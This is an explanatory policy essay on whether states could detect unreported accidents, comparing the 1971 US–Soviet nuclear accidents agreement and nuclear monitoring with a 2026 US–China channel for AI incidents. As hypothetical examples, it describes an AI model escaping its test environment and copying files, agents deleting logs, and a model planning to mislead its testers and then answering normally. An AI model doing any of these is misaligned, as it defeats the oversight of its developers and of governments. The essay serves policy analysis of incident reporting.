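# Observability of AI incidents and the checking of self-reports between states

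## The 1971 nuclear accidents agreement and the 2026 US–China channel for AI incidents

Rival states sometimes promise to tell each other about dangerous accidents, so that neither mistakes an accident for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union made such a promise about nuclear weapons in 1971. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI). In both cases each government would like to be able to notice when the other has not reported an accident, and whether it can do so depends largely on the kind of accident.

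An accidental nuclear detonation shakes the ground and gives off light and radiation, which satellites and seismic sensors abroad can record whatever the responsible government says. Suppose, by contrast, that an AI model escapes the closed computing environment where its developer is testing it, reaches other machines inside the company, copies some files and runs for an hour before an engineer shuts it down. The only trace may be a few lines in the developer's own logs. No foreign government would have a reason to ask about it, and the developer's own government might never hear of it.

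An *AI incident* is an event that causes or could cause serious harm because an AI system malfunctions or acts outside its limits, or because someone misuses or steals it. A *notification duty* is one state's promise to tell another promptly about a defined kind of incident. A *self-report* is an account of an incident from the state or company where it arose. *Independent detection* means learning of an incident without relying on the party responsible for it. *Concealment* is knowing of an incident that the duty covers and not reporting it.

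Concealment here means hiding an incident that a government had promised to report. A government that hears nothing from its counterpart cannot tell from the silence alone whether this has happened. There may have been no incident, or the other government may not have known about one, or it may have known but judged that the duty to report did not cover it. How easily an innocent explanation can account for silence depends a good deal on how the negotiators worded the duty, which is a reason to read the 1971 text closely.

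### The text of 1971

The treaty has nine short articles, printed in full in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*. It grew out of a working group attached to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The two governments signed it in Washington on 30 September 1971, together with an agreement to improve the hotline between their capitals.

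Three of the articles create a duty to notify. Article 2 requires the parties to tell each other immediately if a nuclear weapon may have detonated or may be about to, whether through an accident, an unauthorized act or an unexplained cause, and the incident could create a risk of nuclear war. The party whose weapon it is must also make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it without causing damage. Article 3 requires a party to notify the other at once if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications, again only if the event could create a risk of war between them. Article 4 requires advance notice of any planned missile launch that will go beyond the launching state's territory in the direction of the other party.

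Unlike the rest of the 1971 agreement, Article 3 places the duty to notify on the state that detects something, even if that state had no part in causing it. If an American radar station picks up unidentified objects, the United States must tell Moscow, even if the objects turn out to be Soviet or nothing at all. So the agreement was never purely a system of self-reports. An equivalent for AI would oblige a state to notify the other when an AI agent of unknown origin attacks its networks, whoever built the agent.

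The treaty specifies almost nothing about what a notice must contain. It does not list particulars such as the place, the type of weapon or the suspected cause, and it does not require a follow-up report once the facts are clearer. The only time limit on notices of incidents is "immediately". Under Article 6, the parties are to mainly use the hotline for urgent messages in situations that need prompt clarification, and may use any other means, including ordinary diplomatic channels, for other messages.

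Article 5 covers other situations involving unexplained nuclear incidents. Each party undertakes to act in a way that reduces the chance of the other misinterpreting its actions. Each may also inform the other, or request information, when it thinks the interest of averting nuclear war warrants this, but the article doesn't require the other party to answer. A party also has to notice an incident before it can ask about it. That is realistic with nuclear weapons, but in the case of the model that spent an hour loose inside a company's network, the other state would have seen nothing to ask about.

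None of the nine articles provides for verification. The agreement includes no inspections, no exchange of records, and no body to hear a complaint that a party had failed to report an incident. The closest provision is Article 7, which calls for consultations on implementation "as mutually agreed", so either party could presumably postpone a consultation it did not want. Article 1, on safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use, leaves each party to maintain and improve its arrangements "as it deems necessary".

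Each side was left with its own *national technical means* (the satellites, sensors and interception systems a state uses to check on others without their help), the freedom to ask questions, and the other side's interest in being believed. That interest arguably mattered more than any clause in the treaty. A government whose warhead has gone off by accident has a strong reason to say so fast, since its rival will probably see the explosion and may take it for the start of an attack. A notice under Article 2 would mostly explain an event that the other side already knew about or soon would. The other side would more often miss a contained AI failure if it weren't reported, so a government has less reason to send a notice about one.

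Compliance with Articles 2 and 3 is also harder to check because their duties apply only where there is a risk of war, and the party that holds the facts is the first to judge whether there is one. A government that had said nothing about an accident at a remote storage site could later claim that the accident had carried no such risk, so proof of the accident would not quite prove a breach. Article 4, which requires notice of missiles flying towards the other party, has no such condition. The other party can watch for the missile and knows whether it received notice, so of the three duties, this is the one an outsider could check with some confidence.

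### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026

On 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, Associated Press, 2026). Bessent presented it as a move from opacity towards transparency between the two leading AI powers. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua wrote only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". Four days later, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry described the AI part of the trade talks as the two countries' first dialogue on the subject, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). This is presumably why both governments later wrote of a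 "next" exchange.

After President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own list of results. The White House released its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. The State Council and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese list on Saturday, the ministry under the title *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both lists, which match almost sentence for sentence. Both include a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and an agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

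The American and Chinese versions differ only slightly. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The White House wrote of "Super Intelligence (SI)", President Donald Trump's preferred name for the technology, where the Chinese text has "AI" throughout. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text doesn't mention this. The White House seems to use the term simply to mean AI, but the name would matter if officials used it to define a trigger, because "superintelligence" ordinarily means a system far beyond human ability, and many serious AI incidents could involve no such system.

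As published, neither text's passage on AI commits either government to notify the other of anything, and this shared omission matters more than any difference between the texts. Bessent had proposed a notification mechanism, but the leaders agreed to establish a communication channel. A channel gives governments a way to send messages, whereas a notification duty requires them to do so. In 1971 Washington and Moscow signed separate agreements on the hotline and on accidents, and the 2026 text is much closer to the hotline agreement. Berkowitz noted that some observers had likened the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone", and the comparison is fair for what is on paper so far.

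The texts also don't show who will run it. The AI item is seventh of eight on the Chinese list, between items on counter-narcotics and on two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta. A separate paragraph says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This suggests that the AI channel is outside the military track, although neither government has said so explicitly. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, called the one-page Chinese statement "light on details". It also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management as an effort to make the relationship's stability more durable.

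### From the summit to Shenzhen

Bessent returned to the subject on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The Treasury released the prepared text, which mentioned the AI dialogue alongside new bodies for trade and investment, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Reuters gave the fullest account of the AI passage, published in The Straits Times as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command, and added that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

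"Alerting each other" is closer to a notification duty than the September wording is, but it is one side's description of the arrangement. Shi and Liu's Xinhua report on the same speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026), mentions the dialogue but not the alert channel, though an omission from a short news story is weak evidence. Still, China's published text refers to communication, and the language of alerts and notification seems to have come mainly from Bessent. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent's position is that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. That would permit self-reports without requiring them, and it includes nothing like Article 3 of the 1971 agreement, which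 requires the side that detects something to notify the other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but the account does not mention the incident channel. The following day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report of the interview, does not mention the channel either. Bessent also said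 in the interview that the lead of American laboratories was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks. The two governments might one day have to use the channel to discuss such an attack, and they could well disagree over whether to treat it as misuse by a third party or as a hostile act.

As of 5 December 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that the November exchange took place or that the channel is operating. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

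The two governments have not published most of the terms that would make the channel resemble the 1971 agreement. Berkowitz observed in September that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what notice each side would give. In mid-November, EconoTimes still found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Neither government has published a deadline for notice, even one as general as the 1971 agreement's "immediately". Neither has announced a right to ask about an unexplained event, like the one in Article 5, or mentioned any means of checking a report. Officials may have settled some of these points in private. A lack of verification would not distinguish the channel from the 1971 agreement, which had none, but the Soviet Union and the United States could each see a good part of what the other was supposed to report.

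### The IAPS proposal

The most developed public design for such a channel comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation. Its paper *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh, makes provisional recommendations and was written after the Beijing summit of May 2026 and before the September agreement. The paper starts with the weaknesses of the existing lines. Calls on the Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries require 48 hours' notice. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the air collision near Hainan in 2001, and China left the defence link dormant during the balloon incident of 2023. The people at either end of these lines also lack the expertise to judge what an AI failure means.

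Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which the malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an AI system endangers human life or property in a way that calls for an urgent, large-scale response. Their examples include a malfunctioning autonomous system, the theft and uncontrolled spread of a frontier model's weights (its trained numerical parameters), and a compromised system that attacks critical infrastructure in several countries. They exclude slow-onset problems such as gradual degradation or drift in a model's performance. Other mechanisms would handle clearly adversarial incidents that have been attributed to a state, and the channel would not be used for attribution, intelligence exchange or wider disputes about AI governance.

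This is a high threshold. The incident in which a model roamed a company's network for an hour would probably fall below it, because nobody needed a large-scale response, even though another developer might learn a great deal from such an escape about what its own models could do. The 1971 agreement covered a "possible detonation", and so included near misses that could create a risk of war. A channel with the IAPS definition would also cover some near misses, since the definition requires danger but not actual damage, though perhaps not the early and well-contained ones. Excluding state-attributed attacks is also difficult, because officials may not know whether a government is behind an AI agent's attack in the first hours, when a message would be most useful.

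Karson and Koh propose a three-tier framework for when the two sides would use the channel and how it would operate in each case. The framework draws on distinctions made by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. They prefer the word "notification" to "reporting", because "reporting" suggests a regulator who can demand it. The two sides would exchange factual, technical information about incidents, and regular non-emergency exchanges would keep the channel working between crises. Karson and Koh also want a shared vocabulary for types of incident and a standard template for notices. These would go well beyond anything in the 1971 agreement about what a notice should contain.

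One proposal is for civilian agencies to host the channel, on the view that military channels are especially likely to stop being used when relations worsen. The US State Department could lead, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main point of contact with frontier developers. The department already hosts the US end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which passes notifications under arms control agreements. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's lead AI regulator, or the regulator could lead so that messages reach technical staff without first going through senior political officials.

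Karson and Koh acknowledge that domestic incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would go ahead anyway because building the channel will take time and the risks are growing quickly. A government can pass on only what its own companies and agencies have told it, so for some years a government that fails to report an incident might be about as likely to be unaware of it as to be hiding it.

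The channel would be "communication-only and voluntary", with no enforceable commitments on either side, which Karson and Koh regard as part of what makes it achievable. Under their design, a state that knew of a grave incident and said nothing would have broken no promise, so its silence would not be concealment in the strict sense. A rival that found out by other means would have reason to be alarmed but could not claim that the agreement had been breached.

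## What sensors reveal about nuclear explosions and launches, and what they miss

A government that suspects its rival of concealing an accident needs evidence that the rival does not control. A nuclear explosion usually produces such evidence. An *external signature* is a physical or digital effect of an event that someone can record outside the place where it happened. A nuclear explosion in the open air leaves several: a flash, a radio pulse, a low-frequency sound wave, a tremor in the ground and radioactive debris. Anyone planning a secret test has to keep all of these too weak to be detected, as the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) points out.

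A recorded signature doesn't by itself show what caused it. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a later review from the US National Academies, defines *detection* as concluding that an event has occurred, *identification* as telling an explosion from an earthquake or another cause, and *attribution* as tying it to whoever was responsible. Location often settles attribution, since an explosion deep inside a country is almost certainly that country's own, but it helps much less in mid-ocean. Under the 1971 agreement, Washington would have needed all three before it could conclude anything from Moscow's silence about a flash over Siberia.

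### The monitoring network and its sensors

The largest public network belongs to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna. The 1996 treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, needs nine more ratifications to enter into force, but the organisation already runs its International Monitoring System. When finished, the system will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries (CTBTO, *International Monitoring System Map*). The organisation had certified 307 of these 337 facilities by February 2026 (CTBTO, 2026). Of the planned stations, 170 are seismic, 80 sample the air for radioactivity, 60 listen for low-frequency sound and 11 monitor the oceans. The system includes no satellites, and only a few governments operate satellites for this purpose.

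Satellites are most useful for detecting explosions in the air, which produce a double flash. The fireball starts small and extremely bright. The shock wave ahead of it then heats the surrounding air until the air turns opaque, and the light dims because this outer shell is cooler than the fireball it hides. As the shell expands and thins, the fireball shines through again in a longer peak. In a one-kiloton explosion (equal to 1,000 tons of TNT), the dip comes after a few thousandths of a second and the second peak after a few hundredths. Both delays grow with the weapon's explosive yield, so analysts can also use them to estimate it. Very few natural events produce this pattern. The United States has flown sensors for it since the second half of the 1960s, first on the later Vela satellites and now on its GPS satellites, alongside detectors for the electromagnetic pulse that can independently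 confirm an explosion.

An explosion in the atmosphere also produces infrasound, sound too low for humans to hear, which can travel thousands of kilometres. Wind bends it, so a station's reach changes with the season. With 42 stations working in about 2011, the network could detect a one-kiloton explosion over 80 per cent of the Earth's surface. Sound carries even better under water, where a layer of the deep ocean acts as a channel. The network can detect an underwater explosion of less than a ton across most of the world's oceans. The explosion's gas bubble swells and shrinks as it rises, producing repeated pulses that distinguish the explosion from an earthquake but don't show whether it was nuclear or a large chemical explosion. The National Research Council found that two of the six underwater stations were out of action in 2010. The CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* has since reported that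 coverage is complete for the first time.

Radioactive debris is the strongest evidence that an explosion was nuclear. Fission in an explosion produces a known mixture of isotopes, in different proportions from a reactor's releases. Because the isotopes decay at different rates, their proportions also show roughly when the explosion happened. Filters catch the particles, and analysts run weather models backwards to find where the air came from. The same filters also detect reactor accidents, as Swedish ones did after Chernobyl. The Council cited a calculation that the planned network would have about a 97 per cent chance of detecting debris from a one-kiloton atmospheric explosion within 14 days. For an underground explosion of that size, the figure was 88 per cent, assuming that a tenth of its radioactive xenon, a gas that is very hard to contain, escaped promptly. This evidence can take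 days or weeks to arrive, which is too late to help a government decide in the first hour whether it is under attack.

Rock hides the flash and may hold in the debris, so monitors rely mainly on seismology to detect underground explosions. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides and mainly produces P-waves, the compression waves that travel fastest. An earthquake, in which rock slips along a fault, produces stronger S-waves (which move the ground sideways) and surface waves. Analysts compare the sizes of these waves to tell explosions from earthquakes, and use their arrival times at several stations to locate the source. The number of other tremors makes this difficult. About 21 seismic events a day exceed magnitude 4 worldwide, and the number rises roughly tenfold with each one-unit drop in magnitude. The CTBTO's rule for screening out earthquakes nearly discarded even North Korea's announced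 tests of 2006 and 2009, and the organisation changed the rule in 2010.

Satellites detect missile launches by the bright infrared glow of the rocket's exhaust. Water vapour and carbon dioxide in the lower atmosphere absorb some infrared wavelengths, so Earth appears dark to a satellite tuned to them, and the plume stands out once the missile has climbed above the densest air. From about 36,000 kilometres up, such a satellite can detect a long-range missile within a minute or so of launch and estimate its heading while the engines burn. After the engines stop, radar has to track the missile. The plume doesn't show what the missile is carrying or whether anyone authorised the launch.

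These satellites also produce false alarms. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet system reported five incoming American missiles because sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered its sensors. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false, partly because he thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles.

### The magnitude of a one-kiloton blast

How small an underground explosion can a network detect? To answer this, seismologists convert yield into magnitude. The National Research Council gives the relation for well-buried explosions as

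*m* = *A* + *B* log₁₀ *Y*

where *m* is the body-wave magnitude (based on the P-waves) and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. *B* is 0.75 for explosions above about one kiloton. *A* depends on how well the rock carries the waves. It is 4.45 for eastern Kazakhstan and for Lop Nor, China's test site, but 4.05 for Nevada.

The logarithm of 1 is zero, so one kiloton in hard rock at Lop Nor gives magnitude 4.45, and in Nevada 4.05. The US–Soviet treaty of 1974 capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, which allows a rough check at the high end of the scale. For 150 kilotons, the formula gives 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18, or about 6.1. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) reports the same magnitude for the largest Soviet explosions under that treaty.

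In 2007 the network's main seismic stations had a 90 per cent chance of detecting an event of magnitude 3.4 in Asia, Europe or North Africa, and of magnitude 3.8 anywhere in the world. An ordinary one-kiloton explosion is well above both magnitudes. A tester might stay below them by setting off the weapon in a large underground cavity, a method known as decoupling. Much of the energy then compresses the air in the cavity, and less of it shakes the rock. Decoupling a one-kiloton explosion in salt, about a kilometre down, would require a cavity with a radius of about 25 metres.

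The best evidence for how well a cavity muffles an explosion comes from Sterling, an American test of 1966. The United States exploded 0.38 kilotons in a salt cavity left by an earlier nuclear test, and the seismic waves were about 70 times weaker than they would have been without the cavity. If a one-kiloton blast were muffled by the same factor, its seismic waves would look like those of a 14-ton blast. For such small events the National Research Council sets *B* to 1, which gives a magnitude of about 2.6. The Council's own estimate, based on deeper Soviet explosions in salt at Azgir in Kazakhstan, is 2.4. For hard rock it assumes a weaker muffling factor of 20 to 40, so the same one-kiloton blast would have a magnitude of roughly 2.8 to 3.2.

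The table gives the Council's estimates of the largest explosion that the 2010 networks would have a given chance of detecting, in rock that carries seismic waves well. "Regional" means there are stations within about 1,600 kilometres.

| Monitoring | Chance of detection | Magnitude | No cavity | Cavity in hard rock | Cavity in salt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional | 10% | 2.2 | 6 tons | 100–200 tons | 400 tons |
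| Regional | 90% | 2.8 | 20 tons | 400–900 tons | 1,600 tons |
| Distant stations, northern continents | 10% | 3.0 | 40 tons | 700–1,400 tons | 2,500 tons |
| Distant stations, northern continents | 90% | 3.4 | 90 tons | 1,700–3,600 tons | 6,200 tons |

The figures for cavities probably overstate how well an evader could hide a test. No country is known to have decoupled a nuclear explosion in hard rock, and the factor of 20 to 40 comes from chemical charges of ten tons or less. At Azgir in 1976, the Soviet Union set off 8 to 10 kilotons in a huge salt cavity and achieved a factor of only 12 to 15, although computer models fitted to Sterling had predicted 50 to 65. An evader would also have to dig the cavity, dispose of some 65,000 cubic metres of rock unnoticed, and stop gas from leaking through the cracks. The United States is still gathering data on decoupling. On 30 September 2026, it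 set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, described the experiment as an imitation of a decoupled test.

The *detection probability* is the chance that the other side learns of an incident that nobody reported to it. A monitor may be content with 90 per cent, but a state testing in secret wants perhaps 10 per cent, which means cutting the yield to a little over a third of what would be detected with 90 per cent probability. It also has to escape detection on every test, and a 90 per cent chance of hiding one explosion falls to 81 per cent for two and 73 per cent for three. Accidents are harder to hide because nobody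 chooses their size or digs a cavity for them. An accidental explosion of any substantial yield would probably happen on or near the surface, at a base or in a crashed aircraft, where both the flash and the debris would reveal it.

### An unresolved tremor near Lop Nor

In 2026 the CTBTO put the network's current capability at about 500 tonnes of TNT. Its head, Robert Floyd, told reporters that April that the organisation was "way less confident" below that level, according to the Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw. The figure is for identifying an event as consistent with a nuclear test, which can take a stronger signal than detecting it. This may be why it is higher than some of the Council's detection figures. It is close to the 560 tons that the Council calculated for detection anywhere in the world where the rock carries waves poorly.

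In one disputed case in this range, the United States accused China on 6 February 2026 of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Floyd replied that the network had detected no event that day consistent with a nuclear test. Eleven days later he said that it had recorded "two very small seismic events" 12 seconds apart. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese research institute JIIA, presents the two statements together. Both can be true, because the network had detected something but the data could not show what it was.

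Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reported that a US official, Christopher Yeaw, put the magnitude of China's alleged 2020 test at Lop Nur at about 2.75. The Council's formula gives a yield of about 20 tons for that magnitude if the explosion was not in a cavity. Another official, Thomas DiNanno, said that China had used decoupling, according to NDTV. If so, the factor assumed for hard rock would put the true yield at some 400 to 800 tons. But roughly 370 seismic events above that magnitude occur worldwide each day. The seismologist Ben Dando told NPR, in a report carried by Connecticut Public (2026), that the signal was weak, that only one station had recorded it and that it could still have been natural. The station was in Kazakhstan, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026), which also reported China's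 denial. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found the satellite pictures inconclusive.

Six years after the event, outsiders have only an accusation, a denial and two tiny tremors to judge by. The American government may well have better evidence than it has published. Under the test-ban treaty, inspectors could visit the site to look for radioactive gas or a cavity, but nobody can request an inspection until the treaty is in force.

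### National technical means and their protection

The Council judged that US national technical means were better than the international network. The Air Force Technical Applications Center, which runs the US system for detecting nuclear explosions, has satellites, extra seismic and underwater sensors, and aircraft that collect samples from suspected plumes. It can also focus on the countries that most concern the US government. But much of what it knows is classified, so the government may be sure of a finding but unable to show another country the evidence. The international network is less sensitive to explosions, but any member state can examine its data.

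The limits of detection shaped nuclear test treaties from the beginning. In 1958 the physicists Brown and Bethe warned in *Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground* that burying a test, a technique devised to avoid fallout, might also be the most effective way to hide it. In 1962 the United States insisted on seismic stations on Soviet territory and on-site inspections for a full test ban, and the talks failed. The 1963 treaty in effect banned the tests that the parties could monitor from outside each other's territory. It prohibited tests everywhere except underground, and the parties monitored compliance with their own national means, as Corden recounts.

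National technical means gained legal protection in May 1972, less than eight months after the accidents agreement, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. In Article XII of the treaty and Article V of the interim agreement, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or use deliberate concealment that would impede verification. The term "national technical means" was tactful, since neither government wanted to talk openly about spy satellites.

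The promise did not require either side to change its existing practices in building or overhauling weapons, so a factory that had always worked indoors could continue to do so. The clauses protected the monitoring of compliance with these two agreements, not the monitoring of accidents, though the same satellites did both. Later US–Russian treaties on strategic weapons repeated the ban on interference, but the last of them, New START, expired in February 2026. The United States and China have never had a bilateral arms treaty with such a clause.

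The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 went further and required each side to help the other monitor its missile tests. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as acceleration and the timing of stage separation to the ground. Foreign listening posts can intercept this telemetry, and analysts can use it to work out how much the missile can lift and how many warheads it releases. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began to encrypt some of its telemetry. The SALT II treaty, signed in 1979 but never in force, banned encryption only where it impeded verification, and the two sides then argued about when it did. START required each party to broadcast all the telemetry from its test flights and, with limited exceptions, banned encryption, jamming and other ways of withholding it. Each party also had to hand over recordings afterwards, with the information needed to interpret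 them.

The recordings were self-reports, but the other side could compare them with what its own antennas had picked up, so doctoring a tape would have been risky. New START kept the exchange but reduced it to at most five launches a year on each side.

### The flash of September 1979

Shortly before 1 a.m. Greenwich time on 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic or the southern Indian Ocean. The timing of the flashes was consistent with an explosion of two or three kilotons. Vela satellites had recorded dozens of such double flashes before, and other evidence had confirmed that those were nuclear tests.

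This time the detection was not confirmed. The readings of the second peak from the satellite's two light sensors differed in a way unusual for a real explosion, and its electromagnetic pulse detectors had stopped working. American aircraft searched for debris and found none. In 1980 a panel of scientists convened by the White House and led by Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded that the flash was probably not nuclear. The panel suggested that a tiny meteoroid had struck the satellite and knocked loose fragments that reflected sunlight. Analysts at the Naval Research Laboratory and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought it was a test, and the naval laboratory pointed to underwater sounds recorded at about the right time. In 2018 the researchers Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright strengthened that case by reanalyzing the sound records and citing reports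 of radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep.

The published evidence now seems to favour a test, and most suspicion has fallen on Israel, perhaps with South African help. No government has admitted to carrying one out. A signal this ambiguous leaves a government some freedom to believe the explanation it prefers. President Jimmy Carter's administration had political reasons to prefer an innocent one, since a finding against Israel would have caused it serious trouble.

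### K-129 and other accidents without a detonation

In March 1968 the Soviet submarine K-129 sank in the North Pacific, carrying 98 men and three nuclear missiles. The Soviet government did not announce the loss. Soviet ships and aircraft searched for weeks without finding the wreck, and American naval intelligence noticed the search. Analysts reviewed recordings from underwater microphones and found sounds that pointed to a location about 2,500 kilometres north-west of Hawaii. That summer an American submarine photographed the wreck, and in 1974 the Central Intelligence Agency raised part of it.

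So the United States knew more about the accident than the Soviet navy did. But analysts noticed the sounds in the recordings only after the search gave them a reason to look. The sounds also did not explain the sinking, whose cause is still disputed. If the 1971 agreement had been in force, Moscow could have argued that a sunken submarine posed no risk of detonation and that it therefore did not have to notify anyone.

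Accidents on land have left even less for a foreign sensor to record. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its arming sequence on the way down, and a government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a detonation. Newspapers reported the crash, but the switch's role remained secret for decades. The US Defense Department has published a list of 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. There is no comparable Soviet list, and it seems unlikely that this is because the Soviet Union had fewer accidents.

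Some nuclear accidents set off a weapon's chemical explosive. Designers try to ensure that such a blast produces almost no nuclear yield, and when they succeed, distant sensors have very little to detect. The National Research Council considers properly contained nuclear tests with yields of a few kilograms of TNT equivalent essentially impossible to detect from afar. An accident in the open air would scatter plutonium, but mostly close by.

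An unauthorised act may leave no physical trace if someone stops it in time. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. According to a member of the crew, its exhausted captain ordered the men to ready a nuclear torpedo before other officers calmed him down, though other accounts are less dramatic. The American crews did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear weapon, and the story became widely known in the United States only in 2002. A government can also fail to notice an incident within its own forces. In August 2007 the US Air Force mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and for about 36 hours nobody realised that they were missing.

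### How much of the 1971 agreement the other side could observe

Two of the events that the agreement covers were plainly observable. The first was an accidental detonation with any real yield, under Article 2. The United States could have expected to notice one within minutes, and the Soviet Union perhaps a little more slowly. The second was a missile flying towards the other party, under Article 4. The United States had tested infrared warning satellites during the 1960s, but its first fully operational ones were only just entering service in 1971, and the Soviet Union launched none until 1972. Both had long-range radar, however, which would eventually have detected a missile aimed in their direction.

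Article 2 also covers weapons that might be about to detonate, which the other side would seldom have seen. Article 3 covers alarms in a state's own warning systems, which appear mainly on that state's screens. For example, if the false alarm of 1983 counted as a detection of unidentified objects that could create a risk of war, Moscow arguably had to notify Washington at once. There is no public sign that it did, and the episode became known abroad only in the 1990s.

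The agreement was easiest to check for accidental nuclear detonations, but as far as anyone knows, none has ever happened. Rivals learned about most of the accidents that did happen from newspapers, spies or an unusual search at sea, or never learned about them.

This gap may have mattered less than it seems, because the agreement was meant to prevent a war started by mistake. A government that has seen nothing is unlikely to mistake an accident for an attack, so the accidents most likely to cause a war were generally ones the other side could see. An AI incident, however, could endanger a country that has seen no sign of it. For example, thieves could copy the weights of a dangerous model in one country and use the model against another.

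## Which AI failures leave a trace that outsiders could see

How visible an AI failure is to outsiders depends mostly on how far its effects spread. A harmful plan that a model never acts on will show up only in its developer's records. If a model shuts down a power station, everyone in the city will notice, though they may mistake it for an ordinary power cut. The effects can also be confined to the developer's own systems, other people's computers, or a stolen copy of the model's weights.

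| Where the effects stop | Who could record a trace | How long the trace lasts | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning or training | The developer, and outside testers with access | As long as the developer keeps transcripts and old versions of the model | A wrong answer or a poor test score |
| The developer's own systems | The developer, and any cloud company whose machines it rents | Usually weeks or months, less if an agent deletes logs | A careless employee or a software fault |
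| Other people's computers | The owners, their security firms and sometimes the public | Months for logs, years for public files | A human hacker or spammer |
| Copied or stolen weights | The developer, the network operator and whoever holds the copy | Months for the record of the transfer, indefinitely for the copy | A backup or another large file transfer |
| Physical or economic effects | Anyone affected | Years for the effects, but only as long as the operator's logs for the cause | A power cut, a failed update or a market panic |

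### Where the effects stop

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can store and search this text. If a model works out how to mislead its testers and then answers normally, the text may be the only evidence. Harmful behavior learned in training can leave even less evidence, because it is stored in billions of numerical parameters that nobody can yet read reliably. A foreign government could test the public version of a model for such behavior. But developers keep some of their strongest models private, and a test would show how a model behaves now, not what went wrong in an earlier incident.

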